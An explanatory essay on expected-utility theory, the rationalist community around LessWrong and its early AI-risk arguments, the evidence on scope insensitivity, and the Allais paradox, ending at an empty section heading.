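# Expected-utility reasoning in the rationalist community and its arguments about AI

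## Expected utility and the community that took it as a standard

Expected-utility theory is an account of how to choose when the results are uncertain. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published its modern form in 1944. In the 2000s a group of bloggers adopted it, along with probability theory, as the standard for judging their own thinking. The people who gathered around two of their blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, call themselves the rationalist community. Many of them also helped form the early arguments that advanced AI could endanger humanity. In those arguments, the theory describes how such an AI would behave.

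### The formula

To apply the theory, a person lists the possible outcomes of each option and gives each outcome two numbers: a probability, and a utility, which measures how much she prefers it. She multiplies the two numbers for each outcome and adds up the products. For an option A with possible outcomes o:

EU(A) = Σ P(o if A) × U(o)

The rule is to take the option with the highest total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through an expected-utility calculation for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The chance of rain is 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, and staying dry without one has utility 10. If she takes the umbrella, she gets 5 whatever the weather. If she leaves it at home, her expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take the umbrella.

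If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the three outcomes keep their order, but taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. Her choice depends on the gaps between the utilities as well as their order. In the first version, the utility of carrying the umbrella is halfway between the worst and the best, so she should leave it only if the chance of a dry day is above one half. In the second version, it is a third of the way from the worst to the best, so the chance need only be above one third, and 0.4 is enough.

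The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, proposed measuring such gaps with lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She can choose either a certain trip to Bangkok or a lottery that sends her to Cardiff if she wins and to Amsterdam if she loses. The odds are varied until she has no preference between the two. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

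### The four axioms and the theorem

The long-run argument for maximizing expected utility applies most clearly to repeated gambles, because over many similar and independent gambles the average result will almost certainly be close to the expected one. It is not obvious why that average should matter for a choice people make only once or a few times, such as a career or a spouse.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's answer needs no repetition. They began with four conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences among gambles:

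- Completeness: given any two gambles, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the gamble is identical.

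Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, lists the same four axioms in the community's own wiki. Each can be disputed. Completeness requires a person to have a view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty. Continuity implies that she would accept some tiny risk of death for ten dollars. Many people say they never would, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence has drawn the most criticism since the French economist Maurice Allais attacked it in 1953.

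The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that she always ranks gambles by their expected utility. Preferences are coherent if a utility function and a set of probabilities can represent them in this way.

The traveller example shows roughly how the proof works. Suppose she is offered an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. She is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Continuity guarantees that such a lottery exists, and the proof needs independence to conclude that replacing Bangkok with it makes the gamble neither better nor worse. The gamble is then between Cardiff and Amsterdam alone, with a 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 chance of Cardiff, which is also its expected utility. Any gamble over the three cities can be reduced in the same way to a single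 chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, and she prefers whichever gamble makes that chance higher.

The resulting utility function is unique except for its scale and zero point, which can be chosen freely, as they are for Fahrenheit and Celsius. Setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 puts Bangkok at 4, and these numbers represent the traveller's preferences just as well as 0, 3/4 and 1 did.

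Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they are in a lottery. The statistician Leonard Savage dropped that assumption in 1954. He showed that preferences obeying a longer list of axioms determine both a utility function and a single set of probabilities, usually interpreted as the person's own degrees of belief. Savage's result matters here because the questions that interested the rationalists rarely came with known probabilities. In *Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on the community's way of making decisions, Holden Karnofsky shows how to estimate a probability in such cases. He imagines a ticket that pays $100 if fully self-driving cars are on sale by 2030. He would not pay $80 for it, and he would not sell it for $20, so his probability lies somewhere between 20% and 80%.

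### What the theorem does not prove

The theorem places no limits on what a person wants. Someone who prefers to give her money to charity can satisfy the axioms, and so can a miser. Critics object that if a person may describe outcomes as finely as she likes, almost any odd pattern of choice can pass as consistent, so the standard rules out very little. Defenders reply that there must be some limit on which differences between outcomes a reasonable person may care about, though they have not agreed on where it lies.

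The theorem also does not put different people's utilities on one scale. Two travellers might make identical choices in every lottery over the three cities, even though one loves Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives. Adding up benefits across many people, as arguments about charity usually do, therefore requires an ethical premise that the theorem does not supply.

Utility also need not rise in proportion to money or lives. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli made the point about money in 1738, using a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats half the time and nothing the other half. Its average payout is 10,000 ducats, yet he thought it sensible for a rich man, and foolish for a poor one, to pay 9,000 for it. Suppose utility is the square root of a man's total wealth. A man who owns 9,000 ducats has a utility of about 95 if he keeps them, but an expected utility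 of about 71 (half of 141) if he spends them all on the ticket. A man with a million ducats has a utility of 1,000, and buying the ticket raises his expected utility to about 1,000.5. The first man therefore maximizes expected utility by keeping his money, and the second by buying the ticket.

Karnofsky compares an operation that leaves a patient with one working kidney for certain with one that leaves two or none on a coin toss. Both yield the same average number of kidneys, but if having no kidneys is worth 0 points of health, one is worth 100 and two are worth 101, the certain operation scores 100 and the gamble 50.5. Someone who is risk-neutral about kidneys ranks gambles only by the average number of kidneys, so she would rank the two operations as equal. Expected-utility theory allows risk neutrality but does not require it, whether about kidneys or lives saved. Someone who thinks that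 a thousand lives must count exactly a thousand times as much as one may well be right, but she needs a moral argument beyond the four axioms.

Finally, the theorem does not imply that the person calculates anything. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* says that rational agents "merely act as if" they maximise expected utility, and that the theory is used to assess the results of a decision procedure but is not one itself. Karnofsky compares this to eating, since most people take in a fairly steady number of calories a day but hardly any of them count. Several philosophers go further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if one theorist can represent a person as maximising expected utility with beliefs that obey the laws of probability, another can represent her as failing to maximise it, with beliefs that break those laws. Both descriptions fit every choice she makes,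 so deciding between them requires evidence beyond her preferences, about what goes on inside her.

### Normative, descriptive and prescriptive claims

Normative claims are about how an ideal agent should choose, descriptive claims are about how people do choose, and prescriptive claims are about what advice helps real people choose better. The three are easy to confuse because the expected-utility formula appears in all of them.

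Karnofsky gives the example of travel insurance that costs $10. He puts the chance of using it at 1%, and it would refund a $500 fare, so it returns $5 on average and he should not buy it. This conclusion is normative, and it assumes that utility is close to linear over such small sums. How many travellers buy the insurance anyway is a descriptive question. Whether travellers would do better by calculating the expected value each time or by following a rule of thumb, such as never insuring what they can afford to lose, is a prescriptive question, which the theorem does not address.

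Expected-utility theory is a poor description of how people choose, and psychologists have found many situations in which its predictions fail. That alone does not count against it as a norm for how people should choose, just as people's arithmetic mistakes do not count against the multiplication table. But the norm itself also has challengers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) called expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, meaning the choice of good means to one's ends, and listed four major difficulties for it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

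The prescriptive claim has the least support. Karnofsky is enthusiastic about writing down probabilities and values, but he describes the practice as an early-stage idea with little evidence and a thin track record. He considers the underlying theory solid and sees a large gap between it and the practice.

The rationalists' own statements are mainly normative. In *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?* (2009), one of the community's founding essays, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the word "Bayesian" to beliefs that fit a coherent set of probabilities and to decisions that maximise expected utility. He adds that none of this means behaving like the unemotional Mr. Spock of Star Trek. LessWrong's wiki page *Expected Utility* credits von Neumann and Morgenstern with proving that a rational agent ought to have preferences that maximise utility, which goes slightly beyond the mathematics.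 They proved that an agent's preferences obey four axioms if and only if a utility function can represent them. The "ought" follows only if one accepts the axioms as requirements of rationality, which is a philosophical judgement.

### The community

In 2000 Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the community's oldest institution, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to the institute, its first goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. By 2003 Yudkowsky had concluded that such an AI would not share human values by default, and the institute turned to that problem.

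The blogs came later, partly to help the institute. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* says that Yudkowsky grew frustrated with the reasoning of people on his mailing list, tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence), and eventually decided to teach the thinking skills he believed AI safety research required. In November 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson became the main writers of a new group blog, Overcoming Bias. *A Brief History of LessWrong* summarizes its theme as how to bring one's beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. Yudkowsky wrote for it almost daily. Early in 2009 he moved his essays to a new site, LessWrong, where readers could post their own, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

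Those essays are known as the Sequences, and a collected edition, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, came out in March 2015. LessWrong was busiest between 2011 and 2013, with over 15,000 page views a day at its peak. Around 2013 many of its main writers left for their own blogs, for MIRI, or for the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. Activity on the site declined until a new team led by Oliver Habryka rebuilt it in 2017, and then recovered. MIRI has moved from mathematical research towards public warnings, including the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025.

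The rationalist community shares many members with effective altruism, a separate movement of people who use evidence and calculation to look for the ways to do the most good. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31% had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, though by 2020 the figure had fallen to about 8%. In a 2016 LessWrong survey, 664 of the 3,060 respondents, or roughly a fifth, called themselves effective altruists.

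The name "rationalist" causes some confusion because, in philosophy, rationalism is the view of Descartes and Leibniz that reason can reach important truths without help from the senses. The bloggers hold nearly the opposite view. LessWrong's old wiki page *Rationalist* says that the community's rationalists "are actually empiricists", who treat observation as the test of truth and are rational in the sense used by economists and game theorists.

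### A rule for people and a model of machines

In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, Yudkowsky applies expected utility to both people and machines. He calls it the obvious candidate for a framework for one's own decisions. He also calls it the obvious first guess about what "a sufficiently advanced machine intelligence" would look like from outside, as long as nobody could spot the machine defeating its own purposes. His reason in both cases is that many different theorems point to the same mathematical structure.

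The first use of expected utility is as a rule for how people should choose. If a person breaks it, the rationalist concludes that she made a mistake, not that the rule is wrong. The second use is as a prediction of how capable machines will choose. If they turn out not to choose like expected-utility maximisers, the model is wrong, even if the rule is a good one. The prediction, unlike the rule, also requires someone to show that the way engineers build machines, or the way machines might later revise themselves, pushes them towards coherent preferences. Coherent preferences can be for anything, so forecasting what such a machine would do to the world also requires a claim about what it would want.

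## Biases measured as departures from the standard

In the early 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began the heuristics-and-biases programme, which compares human judgement with probability and decision theory. An experimenter gives a group of people a problem for which the theory has a definite answer. If their answers differ from it in a consistent direction, she calls the difference a bias. She then looks for the heuristic, or mental shortcut, that would produce it.

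In a 1983 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and worried about discrimination. They asked 142 students which was more probable: that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second cannot be more probable than the first, yet 85% of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda sounds more like a feminist than a bank teller.

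Yudkowsky adopted this method of finding errors. In *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?* he asks by what standard people are wrong when they think Bill is more likely to be an accountant who plays jazz than to play jazz. He answers that experimental psychologists use two gold standards, probability theory and decision theory. An earlier essay, *What's a Bias, Again?* (2006), defines bias more narrowly, as an obstacle to truth that comes from how the mind is built rather than from the difficulty of getting information or from limited computing power.

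Many of the programme's results hold up well. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), researchers repeated many classic tasks with more than 2,000 people. In one task, some participants rated a gamble with no possible loss, while others rated versions with a possible loss. The gamble without a loss got the lowest average rating, 2.06 against 2.89 and 2.86, and did so again in a later wave.

The method is most secure when the right answer does not depend on what people want. Linda's case is like that, and anyone who prefers more money to less should prefer the gamble without the loss. But how much to pay to save wildlife depends on how much a person cares about it. Psychologists often apply the same vocabulary to such questions too. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, for example, calls it "non-normative" to be less willing to help some people because one cannot help others.

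### The evidence on scope insensitivity

Scope insensitivity means valuing a benefit almost the same even when it is many times larger. *Scope Insensitivity* (Yudkowsky, 2007) begins with three groups of people who said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

William Desvousges and colleagues at the Research Triangle Institute ran that experiment in the early 1990s to test contingent valuation. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* describes this as a survey method for estimating what people think a public good is worth simply because it exists. Exxon had hired the team after the Exxon Valdez oil spill because it expected the authorities to use such a survey to claim damages. One team member later wrote that Exxon did not pressure them over which studies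 to choose.

The researchers recruited shoppers at two malls in Atlanta and gave each shopper one of three versions of the questionnaire. It asked for the most their household would agree to pay each year, through higher prices, for wire nets over the ponds. The versions differed only in how many birds the nets would save. After cleaning the data, the team had 281 to 288 answers for each version, and the median was $25 in all three.

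Answers varied so much from person to person that the averages are imprecise. The reported spread implies a 95% interval of roughly minus $21 to plus $37 for the difference in average payment between the largest and smallest versions. Even at the top of that range, saving a hundred times as many birds would have raised the average payment by less than half. The number of birds may therefore have had a small effect on payment, but not one close to proportional.

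Yudkowsky reports the averages correctly but leaves out that the questionnaire also gave each number of deaths as a share of the 8.5 million waterfowl on the migration route: "much less than 1 percent" for 2,000 birds, less than 1 percent for 20,000 and about 2 percent for 200,000. This might explain some of the result, because a respondent who cared more about the survival of the population than about individual birds could reasonably have seen all three losses as minor.

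His other examples show the same pattern. Residents of Toronto would pay little more to clean up every polluted lake in Ontario than to clean up those in one region. In a survey by the economists Daniel McFadden and Gregory Leonard, residents of four western US states would pay only 28% more to protect 57 wilderness areas than to protect one.

Yudkowsky also cites a survey about the risk from chlorinated drinking water. When the risk rose from 0.004 to 2.43 annual deaths per 1,000 people, payments rose from $3.78 to $15.23. Payments rose about fourfold while the risk rose about 600-fold, so people responded to scope, but weakly. If payments followed a power law between those two points, each tenfold increase in risk would have raised them by about 65%.

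The "per 1,000" is probably wrong. For *Valuing Drinking Water Risk Reductions Using the Contingent Valuation Method*, Mitchell and Carson (1986) surveyed Herrin, a town of about ten thousand people in southern Illinois. At 2.43 deaths per 1,000, the water would have killed 24 residents a year, more than a quarter of all deaths expected in a typical American town of that size. Mitchell and Carson describe their subject as "low-level risk reductions", which fits a rate per 100,000 much better. If both figures have the same wrong denominator, the ratio between them is still 600, and the argument depends only on that ratio.

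Other studies varied the number of people at risk. *If I look at the mass I will never act* (Slovic, 2007) describes one in which people said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Respondents seemed to be judging the proportion saved. In the same research, people gave less support to aid for Rwandan refugees when the camp was larger, even though the aid would save the same number of lives. Yudkowsky gives that number as 4,500, while Slovic, who took part in the research, gives it as 1,500.

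The psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked some people to contribute to a treatment for one sick child, and others to contribute to a treatment for a group of eight. Both treatments cost 1.5 million shekels, or about $300,000. Slovic reports that people gave far more to a single child than to the group. But people did take account of the number of children when they could compare the two options. When Kogut and Ritov asked other people to choose between giving to one of the eight and giving to the remaining seven, 69% chose the seven.

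Some related findings on emotion and giving have not replicated. Kogut and Ritov's *The "identified victim" effect* (2005) found that identifying a victim, mainly by adding a picture, increased contributions for a single victim but had essentially no effect for a group. In 2024, Majumder and colleagues repeated one of those experiments with about 2,000 Americans and found no such increase for a single victim. Another study offered a choice between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star, either for certain or with a 1% chance, to test whether strong feelings make people less sensitive to probability. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) reports that Many Labs 2, a large replication project, found an effect in the opposite direction. These failures weaken the claim that a vivid image of one victim explains scope insensitivity, but they do not affect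 the bird and water surveys, which measured payments directly.

### From "people do not multiply" to "people ought to multiply"

The essay on scope insensitivity concludes that anyone who wants to be an effective altruist has to think with the part of the brain that processes the zeroes. The argument for this has three steps. In surveys, people pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. Saving 200,000 is a hundred times as good. Therefore people are making a mistake and should multiply.

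Neither the surveys nor expected-utility theory supplies the middle step. LessWrong's wiki page *Scope Insensitivity* assumes it when it calls the larger rescue "two orders of magnitude more effective". The larger rescue does save a hundred times as many birds, but whether saving them is a hundred times as valuable is an ethical question.

Scope insensitivity is not in itself a failure of coherence, unlike the answer most students gave about Linda. Someone who assigns a utility of 0 to saving no birds and 1 to saving any number of them has strange preferences, but they can satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and she will pay the same in every version of the survey. Each respondent also saw only one number, so no single respondent contradicted herself.

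Two explanations Yudkowsky offers differ on whether people are making a mistake. In one, which he calls "valuation by prototype", people picture an exhausted bird soaked in oil and decide how much to pay based on how that picture makes them feel. If they care about every bird, they have misjudged what the rescue is worth to them. In the other, people pay for the warm glow of having done their duty. Someone who wants that glow and gets it for $80 has made no error about her own goals, although a moral critic may think she has the wrong ones.

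Even for human lives, the shape of the value function is open to argument. Slovic draws one normative curve as a straight line, to reflect the view that every life has equal value. He draws a second that gets steeper as deaths increase, because very large losses can threaten a society's survival. The surveys conflict with both curves, but someone who accepted the second would give large disasters more weight than they would get from multiplying the number of deaths by a fixed value per life.

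A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay objected that nobody can keep paying in proportion. If saving ten swans is worth $100 to him, saving 100,000 would cost $1 million, which he does not have. Limited income does flatten payments, but not nearly enough by itself. Suppose a household has an income of $40,000, its utility is the logarithm of its income, and it would pay $80 a year to save 2,000 birds. If saving 200,000 birds gives it a hundred times as much utility, it should pay about $7,260, which is less than the proportional $8,000 but far more than $88. The objection works better if the household sets aside a small fixed sum for wildlife, although spending most of that sum on 2,000 birds would leave little for anything else.

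The same reader suggested that people might pay what they consider their fair share of the cost of solving the problem. This is a more serious difficulty for the bird survey. When Desvousges and colleagues tested early drafts on focus groups, many people estimated the cost of the programme instead of its value to them. The team added a sentence to discourage this, but it may not have worked on everyone. Nothing in the survey's three versions suggested that covering the ponds would cost more when more birds were dying in them, so a person offering a fair share of the cost had reason to give the same answer in all three.

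People's choices when they can see both numbers give the best support for the missing premise. Most of Kogut and Ritov's participants preferred helping seven children to helping one, which suggests that they cared about the number all along but couldn't see the difference when the appeals were separate. This preference does not show that they thought seven children mattered exactly seven times as much as one. The rationalists needed a further moral argument for that ratio, which they made under the slogan "shut up and multiply".

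Whether telling people to calculate makes them more helpful is also a separate question. In an experiment that Slovic describes, participants answered either arithmetic questions or questions about their feelings before deciding whether to donate to hunger relief. Those who had done arithmetic gave less to a named girl and no more to the millions of unnamed victims described in statistics. Doing a few sums is much less than training in careful reasoning, so this is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's advice to calculate, but it is a reason not to assume that the advice follows from the norm.

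### Economists' better surveys

Many economists think the bird survey's result reflects a badly designed questionnaire more than human values. In markets people see several goods and prices side by side, while a respondent in Atlanta saw one number with nothing to compare it with. Choice experiments allow comparison by having people choose among several options. Foster and Mourato found in 2004 that answers were more sensitive to scope in one such experiment than in a parallel contingent-valuation survey. Richard Carson, one of the researchers on the water survey, reviewed more than thirty tests in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997) and concluded that most of them detected an effect of scope.

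Desvousges, Mathews and Train replied in *Adequate Responsiveness to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (2012) that a statistically detectable effect may still be far too small. Payments in the water survey rose only fourfold as the risk increased. Some evidence also suggests that choice experiments exaggerate what people would really pay by more than the older surveys do. The economists' results make it hard to maintain that people ignore numbers altogether, but they are compatible with Yudkowsky's weaker claim that valuations usually rise much more slowly than the numbers do. That claim describes behaviour, and it becomes a criticism only when combined with the ethical premise.

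### Can an experiment show that people are irrational?

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981) that no experiment could show people to be fundamentally irrational. In his view, theorists can justify a norm of reasoning only by showing that it fits the considered intuitions of ordinary people. Those intuitions are also the evidence for what people's basic ability to reason consists of, so that ability cannot violate the norm. Experiments can reveal slips, illusions and lack of education, but Cohen suspected that when most people keep disagreeing with the experimenter, she has applied the wrong norm.

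One of Cohen's examples concerns a patient who has either disease A or disease B. Disease A is 19 times as common, and a test that is right 80% of the time is positive for B. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of A is still 19/23, or about 83%. Cohen thought the patient should still be treated for B, because the frequency of the diseases in the population has no bearing on this particular person.

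Following his advice would be disastrous. Of 10,000 such patients, 9,500 have A and 500 have B. The test reports B for 1,900 of those with A and 400 of those with B. Doctors who treat all 2,300 for B give 1,900 of them the wrong treatment. A person can see this without already accepting Bayes' theorem, so an intuition can be criticised without citing the norm it breaks. The philosopher Stephen Stich added that some people endorse plain fallacies even after reflection, such as the belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely. If a rule were justified whenever it fit people's considered intuitions, those fallacies would be justified for the people who hold them.

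Cohen's argument is stronger against treating scope insensitivity as a bias. Counting patients shows that ignoring the frequency of a disease leads to more wrong treatments, but no similar count shows that a second thousand birds must matter as much as the first. The case for giving them equal weight rests heavily on considered judgements about value, and a critic who appeals to some intuitions has to explain why those should outweigh the rest.

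### Rules that suit their environment

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects that the programme's norms are too narrow. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991) he argued that probability theory, on a respectable interpretation, is about frequencies and does not apply to a single case such as Linda's. When the psychologist Klaus Fiedler asked how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, the share of people who broke the conjunction rule fell from about nine in ten to about two in ten.

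Kahneman and Tversky answered in 1996 that they had reported a similar drop in errors in 1983 and had never claimed the errors were impossible to avoid. Their reply is convincing on the narrow point, because rewording a question to help people see the right answer does not make their original answer right. In any case, the rationalists use probabilities for degrees of belief about single events.

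Gigerenzer also objects that a heuristic should be judged by how well it works in the environment where people use it. One example is "take the best", a rule for deciding such things as which of two cities is larger. Someone following it decides by the most reliable clue that separates the two and ignores the rest. In a 1999 comparison across 20 data sets, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that the rule predicted 71% of new cases correctly, against 68% for multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues. Regression had fitted the original data slightly better, but partly by fitting noise.

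This is good evidence that ignoring information can improve accuracy, and it counts against advice to calculate everything. It is less helpful as a defence of scope insensitivity, because a rule's success in one environment is no reason to trust it in another. Slovic argues that feelings evolved to protect individuals and small groups from immediate dangers, not to respond to distant mass killing. The heuristic could therefore fail Gigerenzer's own test in a case such as a charity appeal for 200,000 strangers. But applying that test requires a measure of success, and choosing one for charity raises the same disputed ethical question.

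### Limited computation

Resource rationality is the view that people should make the best use of the limited time and computing power they have. In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths define the best mental strategy as the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting the cost of using it:

best strategy = the h that maximises E[U(result of h)] − E[cost of h]

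Suppose a donor has $20 to give. Spending an hour comparing charities would raise the value of her gift by a quarter, or $5, but she values the hour at $15, so she should follow her first impression. If she has $2,000 to give, the same hour would add $500, and she should spend it comparing charities. An experimenter who ignored the value of her time would call following her first impression a mistake in both cases, although it is a mistake only for the larger gift.

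This view keeps expected utility as the standard but applies it to ways of thinking instead of final answers. It also fits Yudkowsky's 2006 definition of bias, which excluded errors due to limited computing power. Under that definition, an error is not a bias if the best use of a human brain would still produce it, so a gap between people's answers and the ideal answer is not enough to establish a bias.

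Critics reply that a theorist who can freely assume how much time and effort thinking takes can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Theorists can answer this by measuring the time and effort separately, or by predicting how behaviour will change when thinking becomes easier or the stakes rise. In the bird survey, reading two more zeroes takes almost no effort, so the difficulty of arithmetic cannot explain the result. Working out what 2,000 birds are worth, with no price for a single bird to start from, is much harder, and people who construct an answer on the spot may produce much the same figure whatever number they see. If that is the cause, giving them both numbers at once should make them more sensitive to scope, as it did for the participants who chose between one sick child and seven.

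## The Allais paradox and the argument from sure loss

Scope insensitivity need not break any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. For a case in which people do break one, the rationalists turned to Maurice Allais's attack on independence. In January 2008 Yudkowsky put a simplified version of Allais's gambles to his readers, in an essay that the website Read the Sequences reprints. He first asked them to choose between:

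- $24,000 for certain
- a 33/34 chance of $27,000, and otherwise nothing

He then asked them to choose between:

- a 34% chance of $24,000, and otherwise nothing
- a 33% chance of $27,000, and otherwise nothing

Many people prefer the certain $24,000 in the first pair and the 33% chance of $27,000 in the second. Either preference is coherent alone, but holding both violates the independence axiom. The second pair offers the same two options as the first, except that the chooser has only a 34% chance of getting to play (34% of 33/34 is 33%). If she prefers the certain $24,000 to the gamble, she should also prefer a 34% chance of the $24,000 to a 34% chance of the gamble.

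### Why no utility function fits both choices

Let winning nothing have a utility of 0. Someone who maximises expected utility and takes the certain $24,000 must have utilities such that

U($24,000) > 33/34 × U($27,000)

If she also takes the 33% chance of $27,000 in the second pair, then

0.34 × U($24,000) < 0.33 × U($27,000)

Dividing both sides of the second line by 0.34 gives U($24,000) < 33/34 × U($27,000), which contradicts the first line. No utilities satisfy both.

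The diminishing value of money therefore cannot explain the pattern. It can favor the smaller, safer prize or the larger, riskier one, but it must favor the same prize in both pairs. Suppose a woman's utility is the logarithm of her wealth, counting her current wealth as zero utility. If she owns $100, gaining $24,000 is worth 5.48 to her and gaining $27,000 is worth 5.60. She should choose the $24,000 both when it is certain (an expected utility of 5.48 against 5.44) and when she has a 34% chance of it (1.865 against 1.849). If she owns $10,000, the two prizes are worth 1.22 and 1.31, and she should choose the $27,000 both times. Yudkowsky made the same point in a follow-up, *Allais Malaise*, with one person who needs $24,000 for a life-saving operation and another who has a million dollars in the bank.

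Counting tickets shows why the two choices have to match. The first pair is like drawing one of 34 tickets, each of which wins $24,000. Switching to the gamble gives up $24,000 on one ticket and adds $3,000 to the prize on each of the other 33. The second pair is like drawing one of 100 tickets, of which 34 win $24,000. Switching makes the same exchange on those 34 tickets, so the only difference between the pairs is the 66 losing tickets.

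Several readers replied that certainty has value in itself. Expected-utility theory can accommodate this if losing after turning down certain money is a worse outcome than simply losing. Suppose $27,000 has a utility of 1 and $24,000 has a utility of 0.96. If regret at turning down a sure $24,000 lowers the utility of losing by 0.4, the gamble in the first pair has an expected utility of about 0.959, and a person should take the certain money. In the second pair she has no certain money to regret, so she should take the 33% chance, which has an expected utility of 0.33 against 0.326. Her choices are coherent because "nothing" and "nothing, with regret" are different outcomes.

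Yudkowsky accepted this for anyone who values feeling good about a decision above all else, but he thought the feeling was a poor reason when the stakes matter more, such as when the choice involves lives instead of dollars. In the comments on *Allais Malaise* he also suggested a defence he considered much stronger. Someone who is certain to receive $24,000 in five years can borrow about $18,000 against it today, while someone with a 33/34 chance cannot borrow as safely. Certainty has a practical use here, and a full description of the outcomes would include the loan. Neither defence applies to someone who would still make Allais's choices if the prizes arrived immediately and she expected no regret.

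### Allais's challenge and Savage's correction

Allais devised his gambles in 1952, around the time of a conference on risk held in Paris that May. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, uses the proceedings to show that participants disagreed about how a rational person should choose. Almost nobody defended expected utility as a description of behaviour. Even the economist Paul Samuelson, one of its strongest supporters, called it "rather insignificant" for explaining what real people do. Allais knew the difference between what people do and what they should do, and he meant his gambles as an objection to expected utility as a standard for rational choice. The proceedings do not support Yudkowsky's suggestion that Allais sided with his subjects because psychologists had not yet begun the heuristics-and-biases programme.

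Allais gave two reasons for the choices that break independence. A very prudent person may reasonably put great weight on a large sum she is sure to get, yet be bolder when both options are risky anyway. He also argued that chances can complement one another, so that the value a person places on an 11% chance of a fortune depends on whether the other 89% would bring her the same fortune or nothing. Mongin considers these genuine reasons, but thinks that by themselves they show only that Allais's choices may be rational, not that following expected utility would be irrational.

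Leonard Savage was at the conference to present the axioms that he published in 1954. Over lunch, Allais asked him to make two choices, and Savage's answers broke one of those axioms. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, reconstruct what he did next. He imagined that a lottery with 100 numbered tickets would settle all four gambles:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
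|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Savage had preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. The table shows that if the winning ticket is between 12 and 100, his choice makes no difference in either case. If it is between 1 and 11, both choices come down to whether he would rather have $500,000 outright or ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He decided he would rather have the $500,000, so he kept his preference for Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, writing that he had "corrected an error".

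Allais would have objected to setting tickets 12 to 100 aside. On his view of complementary chances, what those tickets pay affects how much a person should mind the risk on ticket 1. The inconsistency also does not determine which choice to change. Someone who decided that ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000 were worth the risk could have restored consistency by giving up Gamble 1.

Savage's change of mind is the obvious precedent for trusting the theory over an intuition, although his own account is cautious. He wrote that a person who has tentatively accepted a normative theory must study the cases where it seems to lead her astray, and decide by reflection whether to keep her first impression or accept what the theory implies. Dietrich and colleagues point out that Savage found a way of looking at the gambles that brought them under a principle he already found convincing, rather than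 reasoning from the premise that rationality requires obedience to his axiom. In their view, this shows how a person can correct herself, but it does not entitle an economist to classify other people's choices as errors.

Yudkowsky was more dismissive of the intuition. He called it "naive philosophical realism" to suppose that our feeling about which gamble is better directly shows which strategy is wiser. But much of the appeal of independence is also intuitive, so he needed an argument that did not simply prefer one intuition to another, and he described a way to take money from someone with the Allais preferences.

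### The two-penny switch

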